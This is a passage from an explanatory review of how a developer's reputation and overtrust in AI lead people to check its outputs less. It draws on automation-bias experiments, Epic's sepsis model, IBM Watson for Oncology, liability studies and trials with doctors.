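Both systems made two errors in 100 cases, but she thinks the unknown developer's system is more than five times as likely to be wrong. Her estimate of the error rate rose for the famous developer's system, because she had expected fewer errors, and fell for the unknown developer's, because she had expected many more. Still, her estimate for the famous developer's system is only a quarter of the 2% she observed. If 2% is the true rate, she will have to check 400 cases before her estimate reaches 1%.

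Her reasoning is sound if the developer's reputation really was as strong evidence as 500 cases. But she may have given it that weight because of advertising or a colleague's remark.

The last row of the table does contain a mistake. A case that nobody has checked is no evidence, so her estimate should stay at 0.2%. If she counts every case without a visible error as a success, the estimate falls to 0.17%, and it would fall by the same amount whether the true error rate was 0.1% or 20%. The famous developer's reputation also gives her less reason to check. If each check takes three minutes, she would expect to spend 25 hours finding one error by the famous developer's system, but only half an hour finding one by the unknown developer's. She will therefore tend to check the unknown system more and learn more about it.

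Some evidence suggests that people who trust a system look less at the material that could correct it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. Those who trusted it more followed its advice more often and used the underlying evidence less, though the correlation between trust and evidence use was modest (−0.29). One participant who distrusted it explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The study did not vary trust experimentally, so people who habitually check claims may simply be less trusting.

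The calculation probably overstates how well a good reputation survives errors, because it assumes that each error lowers the estimate only a little. Someone who expects a famous system to be nearly perfect may instead conclude from a few errors that its fame was undeserved, and lower her estimate sharply.

### Experiments with names and labels

In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) had participants screen simulated airline luggage with advice that supposedly came from a person or an automated aid, each labelled an expert or a novice. Participants relied more on the "novice" automated aid than on the "novice" human. But when the "expert" automated aid made errors, their reliance on it dropped significantly compared with their reliance on the "expert" human. Even so, they reported more trust in automation than in people throughout.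 A label in a laboratory is a weak substitute for a reputation built over years, so users of a famous product may be more forgiving of its errors.

A later dissertation, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* (Spain, 2009), offers a possible explanation. It describes what psychologists call the perfect automation schema, the expectation that a machine will not make mistakes, which makes its mistakes stand out in memory. In Spain's own experiment, 115 people looked for hidden military targets in simulated radar images, with advice from an imperfect aid described as either an expert or a novice. People with the "expert" aid were more likely to report targets that were not there. The aid's description and its stated confidence affected trust and compliance most when the images were poor and participants could see least for themselves.

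Neither experiment named a real developer, but *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) did. The researchers gave 42 students from computer science courses a practice job interview over video. Several days later, the students saw what they thought was an AI's assessment of how concise and how anxious their answers had been, on scales from 0 to 100. Members of the research team had actually scored every interview by hand, in the same way. Half the students read that a graduate student had made the AI, and the other half read that it came from Meta AI.

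The students in the Meta group gave themselves scores closer to the AI's than the other group did. They had rated six of their answers before learning about the AI, and when they rated them again with its scores visible, they moved their ratings further towards the AI's. They also agreed more with its written advice and said they were more willing to apply it. They reported slightly higher trust, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.269). With only 21 students in each group, the study can't rule out that the description affected trust, but the results are consistent with a distinction between trust and reliance.

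The developer's name may not have caused any of these results. The graduate student's model supposedly used a simple method and 150 interview transcripts, while Meta's used a deep neural network and 63 million news articles. The students also saw the word "Basic" or "Advanced" beside "Model complexity". Any of these details could have impressed computer science students. The researchers tested six outcomes, and dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by six to allow for that leaves only the two results about students' scores significant. The experiment also cannot show overreliance, because the feedback was reasonably good and following it may have been sensible.

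Chevrier (2025), in *Social Reputation as one of the Key Driver of AI Over-Reliance*, let participants bet on ChatGPT-3.5's ability to solve mathematical tasks. They bet on it even after being told that it only processed text, and earned 67.2% less than people who relied on another person's skills. Task difficulty did not affect this overconfidence. Neither did experience of asking ChatGPT mathematical questions, which suggests that participants had learned little from its earlier mistakes or had not recognised them. The more participants saw ChatGPT as socially trusted, the more they relied on it.

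The lost earnings are better evidence that people relied too much on ChatGPT than of why they did. Chevrier attributes the overconfidence to ChatGPT's social reputation, but the link is a correlation, and someone who already likes ChatGPT may both rely on it and assume others trust it. Many people also expect any computer to be good at arithmetic, whoever made it, and they may still expect this after reading a warning that a program "only processes textual data". Later models are far better at mathematics than ChatGPT-3.5, so the result matters now as an example of people misjudging what a well-known system can do.

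*The Impact of Developer Reputation and Expertise on Dynamic Development of Trust* describes two experiments with an algorithmic trading system. People trusted the system more when they received consistent information about its developer's reputation. Errors reduced trust in both experiments. Novices' trust varied widely and recovered after an update improved the system, while the trust of people with financial knowledge changed less. When the errors continued, participants' trust fell but their agreement with the system's recommendations remained high, perhaps because they had no better idea of what to do. The experiments compared consistent information with inconsistent information, so they do not show how much more people trust a famous developer than an unknown one.

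*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, however, found only a weak correlation (0.23) between students' views of ChatGPT's reputation and their trust in it. Reputation did not predict trust once the researchers controlled for other qualities, such as expertise and ease of use. Students who use ChatGPT regularly can rely on their own experience, so its reputation may matter more to people who have never tried it. Reputation may also increase trust by making a product seem more expert, an effect that controlling for perceived expertise would hide.

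These experiments give fair evidence that a description of a system's origins changes how far people follow the system, but much weaker evidence that the developer's name does so by itself. None of them involved a hospital or other organisation choosing a product, where a famous name could affect the most people.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had published a large evaluation of it. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and in its own documents it reported an accuracy of 76% to 83%. Accuracy here means how often the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would achieve 50%.

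In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test on patients other than those Epic had used. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The model scored 63% on the same measure. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it would have flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, about a third. Roughly seven of every eight alerts would have been false. The model also added little to what staff already knew, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis to whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics.

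Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers should do before using it. Results from one hospital system cannot establish the model's accuracy everywhere, and it might have performed better elsewhere, but customers had no independent figures to judge that by.

In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company now recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before use. It also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that reacts to the order can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. In 2024, another Michigan team confirmed that the original model did much worse when they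 counted only predictions made before clinicians began to act on their own suspicions.

Epic's reputation probably helped drive adoption, but hospitals had other strong reasons to use the model. Many already kept their records in Epic's software, so they could switch the model on without buying a new product or connecting it to their systems. Even a hospital with a low opinion of Epic's AI might have tried it for that reason. STAT reported in 2021 that Epic also offered health systems financial incentives to use its algorithms. Reputation may better explain why some hospitals accepted Epic's accuracy figures without running a test like Michigan's, although the cost of such a test and the shortage of people who can run one would also explain that.

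### IBM Watson for Oncology

Reputation played a clearer part in the spread of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. IBM's Watson had become famous in 2011 by beating two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM worked on the cancer product with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York whose doctors trained the system, so the product also had the hospital's reputation behind it.

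The reputations of IBM's Watson and Memorial Sloan Kettering were not direct evidence that Watson for Oncology worked. Answering quiz questions is a different task from choosing chemotherapy, and a hospital can treat cancer very well without being good at turning its doctors' judgement into software. In 2017, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of STAT reported that IBM was selling the system around the world without having run clinical trials of its effect on patients or opened it to critical review by outside scientists. A year later, they reported that, according to internal IBM documents, the system's training had relied on a small number of invented patients and on the preferences of a few specialists for each type of cancer. The documents included examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, such as giving a drug that can cause serious bleeding to a patient who was already bleeding severely.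 Memorial Sloan Kettering said that this patient was hypothetical, and the reports did not show that the system had harmed anyone.

According to the internal documents, a doctor at a Florida hospital that used the system told IBM that the hospital could not use it for most cases and that "we bought it for marketing". The hospital had evidently bought the system partly to advertise Watson's reputation to its own patients. A patient who saw the Watson name there might have wrongly taken it as a sign that the hospital had found the system useful.

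Doctors' agreement with Watson varied widely between hospitals abroad. At a hospital in Bangalore, Watson's recommendations matched those of local cancer specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. A Danish hospital dropped the system after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. Different cancers and methods may explain some of that gap, and agreement does not prove accuracy, since doctors and software can make the same mistake. Still, doctors outside the United States complained that the advice reflected American patients and practice. They could not judge from a New York hospital's reputation whether its choices suited patients with different insurance, drugs and health problems.

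Reputation helped sell Watson for Oncology, but many of the doctors who used it did not follow it blindly. Like expert birders using Merlin, they could compare each recommendation with their own judgment. A nurse has a harder time checking a sepsis score, because it predicts something that may not have happened yet.

### When a reputation is good evidence

Relying on a developer's reputation is often reasonable, because people can't test everything they buy and a company with a good name has a reputation to lose. Econlib's *Brand Names* recounts that the Soviet government abolished brand names on its goods after the 1917 revolution. Buyers could then no longer use their experience with a factory's products to reward or avoid it.

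Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers keeps a firm honest. In their model, a firm can promise high quality, deliver low quality and make a larger profit for one period, after which every customer hears about it and stops buying. If the interest rate is r, cheating is more profitable only when that one period's profit is more than (1 + r)/r times what the firm would earn in a period by staying honest. At an interest rate of 5%, that is 21 times as much. The threat works only if honest sales are profitable, because otherwise the firm loses nothing when its customers leave. Money that a firm has sunk into its brand is also some evidence of quality, because the firm would lose that investment if it cheated.

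The argument assumes that buyers discover the quality of what they bought and tell one another. Buyers of a black-box system may not notice low quality, and then they cannot warn others. If nobody notices, the firm keeps both the extra profit and the customers, and the factor of 21 no longer protects anyone. This can happen even when the developer is honest, because a company that tests its model thoroughly and one that tests it carelessly will have equally satisfied customers if those customers cannot recognise errors. *From Helping Hand to Stumbling Block* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which ChatGPT's help lowered people's scores in mathematics, mainly because weaker participants could not tell its invented answers from its correct ones.

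Reputation is also weaker evidence when a product takes on a new task. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults health advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The researchers described the AI nurse as custom-trained on medical data and ChatGPT as not purpose-built for clinical use. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The difference between the two AI systems was not significant. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's familiar name may have made up for its lack of specialisation, but participants may also have assumed that any such system knows medicine. Each participant saw only one source, so differences between sources were easier to overlook.

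A new population raises a similar problem, as the Michigan and Danish hospitals found. A developer may have earned its reputation honestly, but on patients whose illnesses, records and treatment differed from those at the next hospital. Its track record is still useful evidence, more so if the hospitals are similar, but a local test on a few hundred patients can be stronger evidence than praise from a thousand customers elsewhere.

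A software developer can replace a model and keep its name, a problem Akerlof's car buyers did not have. Some of the old evidence should then count for less. The doctor had estimated an error rate of 0.5% for the famous developer's system, with a weight of 600 cases. If she finds two errors in the first 100 cases she checks after an update, her estimate rises only to 0.7%. If she instead keeps 0.5% as her best guess about the new version but gives it a weight of 60 cases, the same two errors raise her estimate to 1.4%. She can make that adjustment only if the developer tells her that the model has changed.

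## How overtrust reduces checking and hides errors and biases

A doctor who trusts a famous developer's system too much is likely to check it less, and so will probably not discover that the trust is misplaced, because only checking would reveal the system's true error rate. Psychologists who studied pilots and control-room operators described this problem long before hospitals bought AI, and explained it mainly in terms of attention.

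### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Their account begins with someone doing several tasks at once, such as a nurse who has six patients, a ringing phone and an alert system to monitor. She can't attend to everything, and the alert system is easy to neglect because it seems to be working. After weeks without noticing a mistake, she checks the patients' underlying readings less often, or looks without taking them in, and spends the time on more pressing work.

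Then the system makes a mistake while her attention is elsewhere, and she misses it. She doesn't find out unless a patient visibly suffers. Her trust in the system survives, and may even grow, because it seems to have worked again. If she does notice a failure, she trusts the system less and pays attention again, which breaks the cycle.

An experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) supports the early steps of this account. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People whose only job was to watch the engine caught nearly all the failures, so constant reliability was a problem only when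 people had other tasks to do. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) found that the more reliable a system was, the less well people monitored it.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

### Omission and commission errors in the cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran flight simulations in the 1990s to study errors of omission (missing problems that the automation didn't flag) and commission (following its wrong advice). Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers had warned this group that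 the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave wrong instructions on six.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the six on which the aid stayed silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
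| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall, but people who had it missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for people without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of the participants who had it followed all six, and only one followed none. Participants could have avoided each of these errors by glancing at an instrument they knew to be accurate.

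Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found similar errors among professional airline pilots, not just among students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In their simulator, a false warning message indicated an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Almost all the pilots who received the message shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared, and so would sincerely report having checked.

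Overtrust does not fully explain these results. The students in Skitka's experiment estimated that the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People who expect nearly one instruction in five to be wrong have good reason to check the gauges, but the students still did not check them often enough. They gave their estimates after the flights, so they may have trusted the aid more while using it. The attentional account suggests another explanation, that people with an aid wait for its alerts instead of scanning for events themselves. They can do this even if they have only modest trust in the aid.

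Fluent AI reports may make omissions harder to notice. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a separate emergency, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. A doctor reading a thorough report on the nodule would have no hint that anything was missing. The cases were text written from templates, and other language models graded the answers, so the rates may differ in real hospitals. One leading model in the research largely avoided the problem, and in a smaller test, a second AI asked to criticise the reports restored every omitted finding.

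### When a check is worth making

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator who divides her attention as well as possible will still miss some failures. Researchers need to know how often she should have checked before they can call her complacent.

A simple rule gives an estimate. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss from a missed error, and c the cost of a check. Checking pays when

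p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and finds 90% of errors, and a missed error does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile when the probability of an error, p, is above 4 ÷ (0.9 × 1,000), or 0.44%, about one case in 225.

A doctor who believes that an AI's error rate is 0.2% expects each check to save 1.8 minutes on average. Since a check takes 4 minutes, she stops checking. Her reasoning is sound, but if the true rate is 2%, each check would have saved 18 minutes on average. Her belief may come from the developer's reputation, and without checking she is likely to miss the errors that would correct it. In the earlier example, two errors in 100 cases raised the doctor's estimate to 0.5%, just enough to make checking worthwhile, but she had to check the 100 cases to find them.

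The rule doesn't account for what a doctor learns by checking. Checking 100 cases takes 400 minutes. If the error rate is 2%, discovering this would save about 14 minutes on each later case, or roughly 140,000 minutes over 10,000 cases. Even if the doctor thinks there is only a one in 20 chance that the reputation is so misleading, the expected saving is far greater than the time spent checking the sample. At a 2% error rate, though, she would still find no errors in the sample about one time in six. A doctor who will see only a few dozen more cases also gains much less from checking the sample than a hospital would.

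Opacity makes checking less worthwhile, even for someone who knows the error rate. A doctor who can see the inputs behind a sepsis score can quickly spot a mistyped temperature. If she sees only the score, she must either assess the patient from scratch, which raises c, or judge whether the score looks plausible, which lowers d. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the threshold triples to 1.3%.

The person who does the check also rarely bears most of the loss from an error. If a hurried doctor gives a patient's loss only a tenth of its real weight, her threshold for checking rises to 4.4%, and she will stop checking a system that she knows to be wrong in 2% of cases. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants were paid according to their decisions. They followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it contradicted the available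 information and their own assessment, which often led to poor outcomes for them and undesired effects on third parties.

### How a better system can leave more errors

Suppose a hospital replaces a system that is wrong in 5% of cases with one that is wrong in 2%. Staff checked 80% of the old system's outputs, but they trust the new one and check only 20%. The table shows what happens over 10,000 cases if staff choose which cases to check at random and, with either system, find 90% of the errors in the cases they check. The last column gives the total time, counting 4 minutes for each check and 1,000 minutes for each missed error.

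| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, 80% checked | 500 | 360 | 140 | 172,000 |
| New system, 20% checked | 200 | 36 | 164 | 172,000 |
| New system, 80% checked | 200 | 144 | 56 | 88,000 |

The new system makes 300 fewer errors, but 24 more go undetected. With these numbers, the combined loss to staff and patients happens to be the same as before, because staff save 24,000 minutes of checking and patients lose as much through the extra undetected errors. If staff had kept checking 80% of cases, the better system would have cut the combined loss by nearly half.

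With these error rates, the new system leaves more undetected errors only if staff check fewer than a third of its outputs. Staff who can recognise suspicious cases and check those first would catch more errors than the table shows. But a manager who sees only reported errors would see them fall from 360 to 36 and might conclude that the new system is ten times as safe.

### When the errors fall on one group

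The same 2% error rate can hide a bias. Suppose one tenth of the patients face an error rate of 11% and the rest face 1%. The system then makes 110 errors among the 1,000 patients in the smaller group and 90 among the other 9,000, for the same total of 200. If staff check 20% of each group, they miss about 90 errors in the smaller group and 74 in the larger. A patient in the smaller group has a 9% chance of an undetected error, about 11 times the risk for other patients.

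An individual doctor would struggle to notice this. If she sees 100 of these patients, about ten will be from the smaller group, and she will check two of them. She has only a 19% chance of finding an error in either. If she finds one, she can hardly tell whether it is part of a pattern or bad luck.

The hospital as a whole has enough information to see the pattern, but only if someone separates the records by group. Together, the staff would find about 20 errors in 200 checks on the smaller group (10%) and 16 in 1,800 checks on everyone else (0.9%). The combined total would be 36 errors in 2,000 checks, which is consistent with a developer's claim of 98% accuracy. The gap would also look smaller if doctors themselves found patients in the smaller group harder to diagnose, because they would then catch fewer of the system's errors in that group.

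Sorting the records also requires knowing which groups to compare, and the important difference may be less obvious than sex or age. Luke Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It ranked a patient with the condition above one without it about 87% of the time. The figure was 94% for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but 77% for those who did not. The overall score hid the fact that the model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed someone to notice the problem.

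### Cognitive surrender

Chatbots have extended these problems to anyone who asks them a question. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants answered seven such questions. Those with access to an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and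 the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, which involved 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the assistant answered 46% of the questions correctly. Participants with access to it answered 71% correctly when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

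The 80% figure exaggerates how much harm the assistant did, because many people reach the same wrong answers by themselves, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure. The researchers also inferred surrender from the answers alone, so a person who worked carefully through a wrong explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered. Counting both the assistant's right and wrong answers, people who had it scored about 51%, slightly more than those without it. It was not foolish to consult even this unreliable assistant, but people followed it too uniformly.

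In a second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Without the assistant, they answered 33% of questions correctly, compared with 47% for people who had no time limit. Those under time pressure who consulted the assistant at least twice answered 71% correctly when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. If an emergency department buys AI to help its busiest staff, they may likewise benefit most from correct advice and have very little protection against wrong advice.

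In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants, but still followed most of the wrong advice. They had little time to learn in seven questions, and because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Few users of black-box systems in hospitals or police forces get such prompt feedback, so their situation is closer to that of the participants who received none.

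In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This is a correlation, but it is more consistent than Skitka's results with the idea that overtrust reduces scrutiny.

People may also stop admitting they do not know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice made participants less willing to say so, even when they were paid for accuracy. This matters because a nurse who realises she does not know the answer will probably ask a colleague. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so nobody yet knows whether advice that is usually right has as strong an effect.

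### Pressure to agree

A doctor who checks an output and disagrees with it may still hesitate to overrule it. The Sacramento nurse who thought a sepsis alert was wrong needed a physician's approval to ignore it. The law may add to this hesitation. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November Axios article, reports that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with an AI.

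In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing something on a scan (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In a case about missed bleeding in the brain, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

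Radiologists who overrule an AI that turns out to be right are more likely to lose a lawsuit. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports no significant difference, in either case, between missing something when the AI also misses it and missing it without AI. Radiologists therefore have a legal reason to order another test whenever the AI flags something, but no extra legal reason to look harder when it doesn't. Bernstein told Axios that he worried about unnecessary scans and examinations, which cost money and make patients anxious.

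Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. Among participants told what share of the AI's all-clear results were mistaken, only 34% sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding. Such figures could make it safer for a careful doctor to disagree with an AI, but they could also protect a doctor who accepted an all-clear after a cursory look.

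These participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate. They also judged only cases in which the radiologist was wrong and a patient was harmed. The results cannot show how juries would treat a doctor who acted on a false alarm that led to a harmful operation. Axios reports that there are few legal precedents.

Whether radiologists read a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how they are blamed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% thought that a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, had failed in their duty of care. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The first reading also gives the radiologist an independent opinion to compare with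 the AI's, but reading twice takes longer, and a hospital may have bought the AI to save time.

The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Liability for disagreeing with an AI encourages doctors to agree with it. A shield would reduce that pressure, but if it covered doctors who had not checked the AI's output, it would also reduce their reason to check. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors than students accountable for other parts of the task or for nothing. Holding people accountable for being right therefore seems to encourage checking.

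### When deferring is right

The checking rule does not account for the risk that a person will overrule more correct answers than wrong ones, as seen earlier with the sepsis alert. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

The best-known evidence for this objection is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was the better of the two, and adding the AI tended to raise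 it when the person was better. The losses were largest on decisions, such as diagnosing a disease or spotting a fake review, and the combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something.

This shows that many people could not tell when to follow the AI, but it does not show that hospitals should stop checking. The experiments predate current systems, which are much more capable. They also set a demanding standard by comparing people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. A hospital that has not tested a system on its own patients does not know which that is. An average over all cases is also weak evidence about the cases in which a person would have caught something serious.

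Later work suggests dividing cases between AI and people instead of having a person review every one. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky (2025) ran an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of an AI's predictions. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the attentional account would predict, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. The best policy the researchers found was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the prediction in the others added very little.

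Such a policy depends on the AI being less confident about the cases it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose that doctors working alone would be wrong in 5% of the 10,000 cases above, regardless of the patient's group. They would make 500 errors and the system alone would make 200, so the hospital would do better to defer to the system than to ignore it. Errors would fall to 140 if the system decided for the 9,000 patients on whom it is wrong 1% of the time and doctors decided for the other 1,000. But if the system is just as confident about the 1,000 patients it handles badly, the hospital cannot identify them from its confidence scores or from a published accuracy of 98%.

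## What trials with doctors and patients show

Hospitals that use AI usually count on a doctor to catch its mistakes. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that this assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Doctors have more medical knowledge than the students in the puzzle and flight experiments, so researchers have tested them separately, mostly with vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients whose correct diagnosis or treatment the researchers already know.

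### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The trial's abstract, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. Nobody had to use ChatGPT, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

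Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), set out a plan to award doctors points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group's advice contained errors in only three of six cases, so if those errors did not lower scores in the other three, they lowered scores in the affected cases by about 28 points.

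That loss is larger than the harm done by wrong advice, because the comparison group received correct advice on the same cases. Suppose a doctor would score 75% on a case alone, 85% with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice. The two groups would differ by 28 points, but 10 of those points would come from correct advice helping the comparison group. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. The 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem, but the trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training reduced it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 physicians.

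### Does it matter that the advice came from an AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A misleading referral letter or a colleague's mistaken opinion might have lowered the doctors' scores just as much. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong advice, telling half that it came from an AI and half that it came from a person. If the doctors who were told it came from an AI did worse, the AI label would be adding to the harm done by the wrong advice.

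Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already made this comparison with chest X-rays in *Do as AI say*. They showed eight cases to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the doctors read that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

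Doctors in both specialties made many more wrong diagnoses when the advice was wrong. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, while about 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected all of the wrong advice. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to the diagnoses, although the radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it.

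These results support the reply, although a study can miss a small difference, and this one predates chatbots that produce fluent arguments for a diagnosis. But even if an AI's mistake is no more persuasive than a colleague's, it may do more damage. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, whereas software may show them an answer before they have formed a view. One faulty program can also give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals.

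### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

The doctors in these experiments never learned what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that gave this information immediately to a total of 223 people who said they were physicians. They treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

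The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment and AI label | Share of patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
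|---|---|---|---|
| First, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

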